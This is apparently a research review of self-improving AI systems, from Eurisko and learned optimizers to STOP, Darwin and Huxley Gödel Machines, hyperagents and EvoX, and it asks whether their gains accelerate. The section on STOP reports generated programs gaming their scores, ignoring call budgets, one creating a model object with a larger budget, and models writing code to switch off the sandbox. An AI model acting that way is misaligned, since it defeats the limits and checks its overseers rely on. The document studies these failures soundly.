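Eurisko was much less impressive in mathematics than in tournaments. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. None of the heuristics was the kind of powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory that Lenat had hoped for. One reason may be that mathematicians had already explored the elementary parts of these subjects thoroughly.

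Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), emphasize a different cause, the way the programs represented their ideas. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small, blind change often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives something slightly more general. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind changes then mostly produced nonsense.

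Lenat's 1983 paper describes the same problem in early versions of Eurisko. Each heuristic had two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks ran to more than a page. Changing them at random almost always gave a useless or harmful rule. Over six years, Lenat split these blocks into many small slots, later with Eurisko's help. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to work again. But the set of slots had to keep growing, by about one new type of slot for every seven new heuristics.

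In the growth model, this means improvements got harder to find as the program's ideas became more complicated, until someone found a better way to write them down. Eurisko could do some of that redesign, but Lenat did most of it. Language models reduce this problem. A model trained on a lot of code can make a sensible change to a page-long program, whereas Eurisko's operators would probably have broken it. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that natural language gives agents a far smaller and more useful space of changes to search.

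Lenat came to think that the main problem was lack of knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that learning programs had trouble scaling up because they knew too little about the world. Lenat (1989) estimated in *When Will Machines Learn?* that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old child about a billion. He argued that people learn mostly by extending what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. In 1984 he had turned to Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by hand, hoping that the program would eventually know enough to learn mostly by itself.

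Both explanations are plausible, but for decades others could not easily test them. Lenat kept Eurisko's code private, and the published papers left out much of the technical detail. In an online post, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was kinder to Lenat, pointing out that most AI projects of the time were not examined further after a few impressive examples.

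White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a programmer found the code for both programs in a public archive of old Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a revived Lisp system. Someone could now run Eurisko with and without a person weeding out its heuristics each morning, which would show how much the person contributes much better than Lenat's 60/40 guess does.

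### Optimizers that trained one another

A group at Google later built a closed loop out of neural networks. During training, a program called an optimizer adjusts a network's weights at each step. Standard optimizers, such as Adam, use formulas that people designed. A learned optimizer uses a neural network instead, and another optimizer has to train that network.

Researchers usually trained learned optimizers with a hand-designed one. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), by Metz, Freeman and colleagues, showed that a finished learned optimizer could train new ones from scratch, much as some compilers can compile their own source code. But the finished optimizer did not improve while it did so. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), the group removed the hand-designed optimizer completely. They started with ten learned optimizers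 with random weights and had them train one another.

The system has three layers. At the bottom, a learned optimizer trains an ordinary network on a task such as classifying images or modeling language. In the middle, another learned optimizer adjusts the first one's weights so that it trains networks better. At the top, an evolutionary method called population-based training selects which optimizers to keep and which ones do the training.

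About every three hours, the top layer picked two optimizers at random and tested them on 100 tasks. It kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, it then replaced the trainer with another member of the population. Good trainers tended to stay in use because the optimizers they trained tended to win.

At first the optimizers learned very slowly or failed completely, as expected when random networks train other random networks. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. From then on they also trained one another faster. By the end they did better than Adam even with its learning rate tuned for each task, at least on the kinds of task used in training.

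This is the clearest sign of acceleration in any of these early systems. It arose because training an optimizer is itself a case of training a neural network, so when these optimizers got better at their ordinary work, much of that gain also helped them improve each other.

The starting point also made acceleration easier. A random optimizer is almost useless, so it can improve a great deal before it nears any limit. Even an ordinary training run with a fixed optimizer can start slowly and then speed up. Measuring how much the feedback contributed would require training the same optimizers with Adam throughout, on the same hardware, and comparing the two curves. The published curves compare the learned optimizers with Adam on the 100 tasks, which shows how good they became but not how much faster they improved by training one another.

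Metz and colleagues report no point at which progress levelled off. They ran the experiment for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, which comes to 120 million core-hours if it used the whole cluster. The run was long enough to show the loop speeding up from a very low level, but too short to show how long the speed-up could last. People chose the tasks, the design of the networks and the rule for selecting among them, and the loop did not change these.

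### STOP: giving an improver its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used a language model in the self-improvement loop. It began with a short program called the seed improver, which takes a solution to a task and a function that scores solutions. The seed improver prompts the model for several better versions and returns the one that scores highest. Given a slow sorting program and a timer, for example, it would prompt the model for faster programs and return the fastest.

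The seed improver is also a program, so it can work on its own code in the same way. All it needs is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues call this score the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L))

D is a set of practice tasks, |D| is the number of tasks in it, and the sum runs over all of them. Each task has a scoring function u and a starting solution s. L is the language model, and I(u, s, L) is the solution that the improver I produces with the model's help. The meta-utility of an improver is therefore the average score of its solutions. Each round goes as follows:

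1. The current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve, and the meta-utility as the scoring function.
2. It asks the language model for rewrites of that code.
3. It tests the rewrites by running them on the practice tasks and averaging their scores.
4. The rewrite that it returns becomes the improver for the next round.

If I₀ is the seed improver, the improver after round t is Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L). Each improver rewrites itself to produce the next, for a number of rounds fixed in advance. This takes a lot of computation, as outer loops usually do. If an improver tests ten rewrites on five tasks and makes twenty calls per task, testing alone takes a thousand calls per round.

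The meta-utility measures how well an improver does on ordinary tasks, but doesn't directly reward skill at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues hoped that improvers that did better on ordinary tasks would also be better at rewriting improvers, but recognized that they might not be.

### The search methods that GPT-4 proposed

The main experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021. The seed improver contained only a basic search, and GPT-4 suggested many ways to extend it. The most common was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best solutions so far and tries to improve each one. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms, which alter solutions at random and combine pairs of them. Many of these were hopeless because they altered random characters in a program, but some sensibly used the language model to make the alterations.

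Other proposals improved a program one function at a time, or treated the choice among candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, spending more tests on the ones that seemed best. GPT-4 also generated a proposal that used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, but does so less often as the search goes on. One improver from the tenth round kept the three best solutions, switched between refining them and trying more varied ideas, and adjusted the balance according to which had worked better.

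GPT-4's beam search resembled Tree of Thoughts, a method for exploring several lines of reasoning that researchers published well after GPT-4's training data ended. But beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing were standard methods long before language models existed, so GPT-4 was mostly applying known ideas in a new setting. Applying known ideas can produce quick gains, but a loop that depends on them should slow down once it has tried the best ones, unless the model can also invent new ideas.

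### Results by round, and on new tasks

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program is given ten-bit strings, each labeled according to whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to work out the correct labels for new strings. The prompt asking GPT-4 to rewrite an improver had placeholders in place of the puzzle, so GPT-4 could not write a trick for this puzzle into the improver's code.

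With GPT-4, the seed improver's solutions scored about 61%. Across five runs, the average score on unseen puzzles rose over the first one to three rounds, although a single run could get worse between rounds. A hand-written greedy improver, which kept editing its best solution until the budget ran out, scored 64.2%, so a simple change to the search policy was enough to beat the seed by about three points.

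Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying random logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
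| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The fourth-round improver beat the seed on all five tasks, though by very little on the last. This is good evidence that STOP found a better general search tool. It is weaker evidence that the program became better at improving search tools, which is what matters for acceleration, because all five tasks are ordinary problems. Having the seed and fourth-round improvers each rewrite the same search tool, then comparing the results, would provide stronger evidence.

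### Why weaker models made the loop run backwards

Average scores fell over the rounds when the same procedure used two weaker models, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%.

GPT-3.5's seed improver scored 65% on the parity puzzle, 4 points more than GPT-4's, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5 was much worse at improving the improver, which shows that a model's performance on an ordinary task can reveal little about its ability to do this.

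GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas, including genetic algorithms, but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers made random text replacements in a few lines of the program they were editing. These edits were more likely to break an improver than a short puzzle solution, because the improver's code was longer. In other runs, most proposed changes were so harmful that the best-scoring improver was one that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Once such an improver was in use, progress stopped. Mixtral's performance declined less sharply, partly because it made small and mostly harmless changes, such as better documentation.

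A closed loop can compound damage as easily as gains. In a hypothetical example, an improver that gets 5% better each round, on average, would be about 63% better after ten rounds, while one that gets 5% worse each round would be about 40% worse. A modest difference between base models can therefore decide whether the loop works. Unlike a Gödel machine, STOP doesn't require proof that a rewrite is useful before adopting it, so a harmful rewrite can take over.

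This comparison covers only three models and one main task, so it can't show exactly how capable a model has to be for the loop to work. All three models are more than two years old, and a loop that failed with GPT-3.5 might work with a small current model. The more lasting lesson is that the loop depends on the base model for both the ideas and the skill to implement them.

### Familiar problems with the score

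STOP also produced programs that exploited flaws in their scoring, as Eurisko's H59 had. In one early test, the scoring code did not check the shape of the answers, and a rewritten program scored more than 1,000% accuracy by returning an array with the wrong dimensions.

Budgets caused a similar problem. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, most of the first programs still kept to them. But programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected those. At least one rewrite tried to create a new copy of the language-model object with a larger budget. Any claim of acceleration therefore needs a fixed budget that the improver can't edit.

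Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often the models tried to switch off a sandbox, a set of restrictions on what the generated code could do. In 10,000 attempts each, GPT-4 produced code that appeared to bypass it 0.42% of the time and GPT-3.5 0.12%. A written warning did not reduce the rate. In code comments that mentioned removing the sandbox, the models usually gave efficiency as the reason. A search that tries thousands of rewrites and keeps the highest scorers will find and select even a rare cheat if it raises the score.

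Zelikman and colleagues (2023) did not think STOP's harnesses were better than those experts wrote by hand. They also noted that because STOP keeps only one improver at a time, a bad rewrite can spoil every later round, and they suggested that a population of improvers might work better. Two years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of earlier agents to build on. Its agents edited their own code to do real software work instead of small puzzles.

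## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and makes modified versions of it over 80 rounds. The first agent is a frozen language model with two tools. One runs commands, and the other opens files but can change them only by overwriting the whole file. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept this agent basic, which left plenty of room for improvement.

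In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the results of the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child. The child attempts a set of coding problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score; otherwise the system discards it.

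An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on *α*, the share of problems it solved, and *n*, the number of working children it already has. It is proportional to this weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be picked. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, and the two become about equally likely to be picked. This gives weak agents a chance to produce useful descendants. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two that scored lower than their parents.

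### What the rewriting achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems that people reported in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in six programming languages. Each child first tried 10 problems, and promising ones tried 50 more. The strongest agents on SWE-bench then tried another 140.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems that the search used to compare agents, so some of its apparent gain came from luck or a good fit to those problems.

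The agents' most useful changes let them view particular lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and make several attempts at a problem. They used another model call to choose the best attempt.

Some of these changes worked well with other models. The harness that the search developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness from the Polyglot run, which used o3-mini to solve the problems, added only about one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues tried it with either Claude model.

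They also ran three altered versions of the system, each without one of its main features:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced the Darwin Gödel Machine's performance the most, but that version also had no way to select good changes, because each working child replaced its parent even if it was worse. The version that always edited the best agent is a better test of whether keeping weaker agents helps. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench.

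The important comparison for acceleration is between the full system and the version in which the first agent makes every edit. That version improved early, then slowed down and finished 11 points behind on SWE-bench, as we would expect if agents became better at improving agents as they became better coders. However, the full run cost about $22,000, while the run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. Luck could also explain much of the gap, because the public logs contain only one SWE-bench run of each version.

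The full system could not change every part of its own improvement process either. Zhang and colleagues held fixed the base model, the rule for choosing parents, and the step in which o1 proposes a change. A better coding agent could therefore carry out proposals more skillfully, but it could not choose them.

### Do better coders make better edits?

The system's potential to accelerate depends on whether better coders are also better at modifying themselves, as Zhang and colleagues assumed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examines this assumption using the public logs.

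One test examined whether the edits addressed the failures that prompted them. The system usually picks the failed task at random from all those the parent failed, which creates a kind of natural experiment. If the proposal addresses what went wrong, the child should fix that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 modifications, the child fixed the chosen task 12 times (8.3%) and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more for the chosen task.

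This suggests that the system made little use of the details of each failure. The edits may still have been useful, because o1 was prompted to suggest general improvements, and a change that helps equally with every task would show no advantage on the chosen one. At one point, three different failures led to the same sensible proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

Most edits also did little for the overall score. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6 others. The average gain was 1.1 points, but individual edits varied widely, so the archive contained some large improvements to select from.

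Rong He then simulated the runs with edits that were as varied as the real ones but had an average effect of zero. The best agent in the simulated full system typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. When the first agent made every edit, the best agent typically reached 44% in the simulation, compared with 39% in the real run. The simulated results varied so much from run to run that each real result was well within the normal range for the other version. The 11-point gap between the real results could therefore be luck.

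The simulation took the spread of the edits and the share of working children from the same logs, so it can't prove that this is what happened. But it shows that selection could produce the whole rise to 50% even if no agent became better at choosing helpful edits. The final agent would still be a much better coder than the first, because it would have accumulated the edits that happened to work.

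The logs also show no sign that better agents made more valuable edits. If anything, the gain from an edit was slightly smaller when the parent was better, though the difference could be due to chance. This isn't conclusive, because a better parent has fewer failures left to fix, which could hide an increase in editing skill.

Self-editing did seem to help in one way. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. The improved agents apparently broke their own code less often, giving the search about 1.6 times as many usable agents in the same number of rounds. Better coding can speed up the loop this way, but the gain is limited, because even if every child worked, there would be only about three times as many usable agents as when the first agent made every edit.

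### Judging an agent by its descendants

If an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do, it may be better to evaluate the descendants directly. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They first tested the usual scores by comparing, for every agent in a finished run, the score used to choose parents with the best score that any of the agent's descendants achieved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

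The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent A solves 6 problems out of 10 and agent B solves 5. Each has three children, which try 10 problems each. A's children solve 9 of their 30 problems and B's solve 18. The pooled results are 15 out of 40 for A and 23 out of 40 for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B next even though A itself scored higher. The choice is partly random, but becomes less so as the budget runs out.

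The pooled score also lets the system use its tests more carefully. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of problems, even if the agent does badly at the start. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests an agent on one problem at a time and can stop if the agent keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least as large as the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

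The pooled scores correlated much more strongly with the later success of descendants (0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot). To make the test fair, Wang and colleagues left out the results most closely tied to the success they were trying to predict.

Better predictions led to only slightly better agents. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of a 60-problem SWE-bench sample, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% after 800 tests and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used much less computing, with 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of this saving came from running edits and tests in parallel, so processors spent less time waiting.

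With a budget of 8,000 tests, the system raised GPT-5 mini's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems from 53.2% to 61.4%. On problems from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent.

Wang and colleagues treat the success of an agent's descendants as a measure of its potential for self-improvement, but descendants also inherit their ancestor's code. An agent that already solves half the problems will probably have children that do well, even if it is mediocre at making improvements. In the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, about two thirds of any difference in score between parents carried over to their children. A successful clade is a good place to keep searching, but we can't tell from its success whether its agents have become better at making changes.

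The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents base their edits on more than a single failure. An agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks to look for a recurring weakness, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. This could help with the problem Rong He found, because a comparison makes it easier to tell a general weakness from a failure specific to one task.

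The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the harness. The same harness reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A search that rewrites harnesses can evidently achieve much more than the first Darwin Gödel Machine did, although scores this high leave little room for further gains on Polyglot.

In both of these newer systems, people improved the outer loop. Wang and colleagues wrote a better rule for choosing parents, and Liu and colleagues wrote better ways to diagnose failures. A system that accelerated by itself would have to make at least some of these improvements without human help.

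### Hyperagents: an improver that can rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on its ordinary tasks and its self-editing both being coding. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily get better at editing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation by including the improver in the program that the system can edit.

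A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the ordinary work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can rewrite the task agent, itself or both. It receives no instructions from a separate model about what to change. At the start, its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

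The rest of the system resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine and samples parents from an archive. The improver can't change the base model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the median. In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, with their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. Being able to rewrite the improver therefore gave them no obvious advantage in coding, the one area where the older system already worked.

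It helped much more elsewhere. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Another was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. These were the results on held-out tasks, scored from 0 to 1 for paper review:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
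| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver on both tasks. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant. Matching it is still an achievement, because the hyperagents had to work out for themselves how to improve, while people had rewritten the other system's diagnosis step for the new tasks.

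Several improvers added code to summarize earlier test results before making a change. One kept notes on its attempts at paper review, recording that version 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, and that version 66 accepted too many, at 94%. Another planned ambitious changes when many rounds remained and safer ones near the end. No one had told them to add these features. The notes would be little use on a new task, but keeping notes and checking results might still help.

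### Measuring the improver with imp@k

To find out whether the improvers had really got better, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. It is the gain that an improver achieves within *k* attempts while the improver itself stays unchanged:

imp@k = (score of the best new task agent) − (score of the starting task agent)

If an improver starts with a task agent that scores 0.20 and the best of the agent's next fifty versions scores 0.55, the improver's imp@50 is 0.35. Zhang and colleagues chose the best version on one set of tasks and measured the gain on another, so a lucky score on the first set would not count as a gain.

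They applied this to a task the hyperagents had never seen, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The grader gives each solution one of four marks, and its score is the share of marks that match those of human experts. From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to distant descendants. They then froze each hyperagent's improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

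The transferred hyperagents achieved a median imp@50 of 0.630, while the initial hyperagent achieved 0.0. To see which part was responsible, Zhang and colleagues also transferred the improver and the task agent separately:

| Part transferred | Median imp@50 | Worst of five runs | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 | 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
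| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improver. When only the improver was transferred, the worst result was 0.55, far above the best result of 0.13 when nothing was transferred. This comparison is very close to a swap test, since the old and new improvers started with the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. It is much stronger evidence of a better improver than a rising benchmark score would be, and it shows that the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0 in the same test.

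The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial task agent scored zero because the evaluator counted every answer as wrong for being in the wrong format. Even a large improvement in the agent's reasoning would not change the score until the improver fixed the format.

That repair alone could account for a large part of the 0.630. In paper review, the first agent had the same problem, and a later version that accepted 99% of papers got 49% of them right, so an agent could go from zero to nearly one half by giving the same valid answer almost every time. Guessing would work less well in the grading task, which has four possible marks, but the base model there, o4-mini, was already good at mathematics and may have needed little more than a way to give valid answers.

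Finding the format problem takes some skill. The original improver could have looked at the test results but had no instruction to do so, and it made almost no progress in four of its five runs. The transferred improvers had code that read the results and flagged errors. Learning to check what went wrong is a very useful improvement, but an improver can learn it only once. The gain of 0.630 started from an agent that could not give valid answers, so we can't infer from it how quickly the same improver would make progress with an agent that already gives them.

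Zhang and colleagues also tried starting with a grader that already worked, ProofAutoGrader, which other researchers had written by hand. They combined it with a transferred improver and let the hyperagent improve itself for 200 rounds. Its score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. These gains are useful but much smaller than 0.630. They did not report what the original improver would have achieved from the same starting point, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the transfer.

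### A head start or faster progress?

The strongest claim in *Hyperagents* is that improvements could compound, so that what a hyperagent learns on one task helps it improve faster on the next. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep rewriting their improvers for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that started with transferred code reached 0.640 (plausible range 0.550–0.720), and those that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not statistically significant.

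The results after 50 and 200 rounds are consistent with the transfer giving the hyperagents a head start. The original improver made no progress in 50 rounds when it could not change itself. When it could rewrite itself and had 200 rounds, it apparently learned the skills it needed and almost caught up with the transferred improvers. Those improvers already had the skills and reached 0.630 in 50 rounds without changing further. With 200 rounds and the freedom to keep rewriting themselves, they scored only about 0.01 higher, although this compares two separate experiments.

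The transferred hyperagents' lead shrank from about 0.6 to 0.03, which looks much more like the result of a head start than of a lasting advantage in their rate of improvement. With a lasting advantage, their lead should have grown as long as there was room to improve. With a head start, they would reach the same plateau earlier, and the others would catch up once progress slowed.

A lasting advantage may not have shown up on this benchmark. The hand-written grader scored 0.670 and the best agent in any of these experiments scored 0.700, so both groups may have been close to the limit for this model and these tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores. A harder task would help test for a lasting advantage. It would also help to move the same hyperagents through several new tasks in turn and check whether imp@50 kept rising, because the gain from a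 single transfer, however large, can't show whether the next gain would be larger.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they regard as a long-term goal. They also report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. They measured progress per round, but evolved agents could make more model calls in each round than the first agent did, so some of the faster progress may have come from using more computation.

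### Letting hyperagents choose their own parents

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. This rule is the outer loop's search policy, so a system that improved it would be improving its own search more directly.

The hyperagents began with a rule that chose parents at random. In every run, they soon replaced it with a version of upper confidence bound, a well-known method that favors high-scoring options but gives a bonus to those rarely tried. In some runs, they later added a way to detect when progress had stalled and then explore more widely.

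The average score on paper review and robot rewards reached 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with a rule the hyperagents could edit, and 0.532 with a rule Zhang and colleagues had written by hand. None of these differences was statistically significant after five runs of each version. The hyperagents may have improved on random choice, but there is no sign that they found a better rule than the handwritten one.

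As with STOP, the model mostly supplied methods researchers already knew. Zhang and colleagues think the hyperagents' rules may have become too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. The experiment's scoring was probably also a problem. Each round used the rule from the newest agent in the archive, regardless of its score, and scores depended only on paper review and robot rewards. An excellent rule for choosing parents didn't raise an agent's score, and the next agent could replace the rule immediately. To select good search policies, a system would have to score each one by the progress it produces.

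## Rewriting the search procedure itself: EvoX, robot agents and SelfSearch

Unlike the hyperagents experiment, EvoX scores each search strategy by the progress it produces. It starts with a strategy that randomly picks which programs to modify. When progress stalls, a language model writes a new strategy, which replaces the old one mid-search. The models, the evaluator and the procedure for writing new strategies stay fixed.

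### How EvoX changes its strategy

The inner loop usually makes 100 attempts to find better solutions. After about every ten attempts, EvoX checks how much the best score has risen. It keeps the current strategy unless the rise is too small, in which case the outer loop replaces it.

To decide which earlier strategies to build on, EvoX gives each one a score:

J = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) / √W

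Here s_start and s_end are the best solution scores at the start and end of the window, and W is the number of attempts in it. The log term gives more weight to gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to make. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts about four times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

GPT-5 then receives one of the better earlier strategies, a few others for inspiration and a summary of the search so far. The summary covers how widely the scores vary, how long ago the last improvement came and which programs the search has used most often. GPT-5 writes a new strategy. If the code passes a validity check, EvoX switches to the new strategy and keeps the solutions it has already found.

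Liu and colleagues describe a run in which EvoX had to write a filter for a noisy signal. A good filter removes noise and stays close to the true signal, without lagging or adding false changes in trend. Random choice produced simple moving averages, and progress soon stalled. At attempt 20, EvoX switched to refining the best program, which hardly helped because that program was still a moving average.

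At attempt 40, it switched to a strategy that combined programs with different strengths. For example, if the program to be modified was smooth but slow to react, the strategy also gave the model one that reacted quickly. This led to new hybrid designs and the largest gain of the run, 0.119 points. Two more switches, first to bolder changes and then to small refinements, added 0.056 and 0.022 points. The final score was 34% higher than with random choice throughout.

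The shrinking gains don't look like acceleration, though they may only mean the filter was nearing the best possible score. They also show a weakness in how EvoX scores strategies. Strategies take turns, so the early ones get the easy gains, and a poor early strategy can outscore an excellent later one. In a circle-packing run, random choice came first and raised the score by 0.59, while no later strategy raised it by more than 0.04. The log term only about doubles over that range, far too little to make up for a fifteenfold difference.

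### Did changing the strategy help?

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming. On 172 open-ended programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three other search systems, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. But those systems differ from EvoX in many ways, so a fairer control is EvoX's own starting strategy, random choice, kept for all 100 attempts. These are some of the average scores with Gemini 3 Pro as the base model:

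| Task | Best of the three other systems | Random choice | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal filter (higher is better) | 0.617 | 0.553 | 0.735 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.622 | 2.556 | 2.633 |
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 4,109 | 4,037 | 4,268 |
| Language-model analytics (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.728 |
| Cloud transfer cost (lower is better) | 708 | 630 | 624 |

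Across the 14 mathematics and systems tasks, each tried with two base models, EvoX had a better average than random choice in 26 of 28 comparisons. That is good evidence that changing the strategy helps, although many of the differences were tiny and each average covers only three runs. Random choice also beat all three of the other systems in half of the 12 systems comparisons, so some of EvoX's lead over them is weak evidence for EvoX itself. It is unclear whether EvoX beat GEPA on the signal-filter task with GPT-5, because GEPA scored 0.689 and Liu and colleagues give EvoX's average as 0.711 in one table and 0.658 in another.

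On one geometry puzzle, EvoX also started from each of four standard strategies, including beam search, and each time it kept improving after the fixed version had levelled off. On the same puzzle, EvoX and GEPA both reached a target score for less than $1 in model calls, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40.

These results don't compare EvoX with a fixed strategy at equal total cost, because EvoX makes extra model calls to write its strategies. The extra cost is probably small, since a run has only about ten windows. A bigger gap is the lack of a control that switches among a few ready-made strategies whenever progress stalls. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's new strategies and how much came from switching strategies at all.

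### Does the strategy writer improve?

EvoX's strategy writer is GPT-5 with a fixed prompt. During a run it receives more and more examples of what has worked, so its later strategies may be better informed. But EvoX uses the new strategies only to choose among solutions such as signal filters, not to write the next strategy. It can therefore speed up one search, but not the process of finding better strategies. Each new task also starts again from random choice, with an empty record of strategies.

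*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, removes part of this limit. A single agent runs the search and can rewrite nearly all of it, including its memory, its diagnostic tools and the procedures it uses to revise itself. Only the task's evaluator and the budget of 100 attempts are fixed. The agent can pause after any number of attempts, study the results, change its own code and continue with the same solutions.

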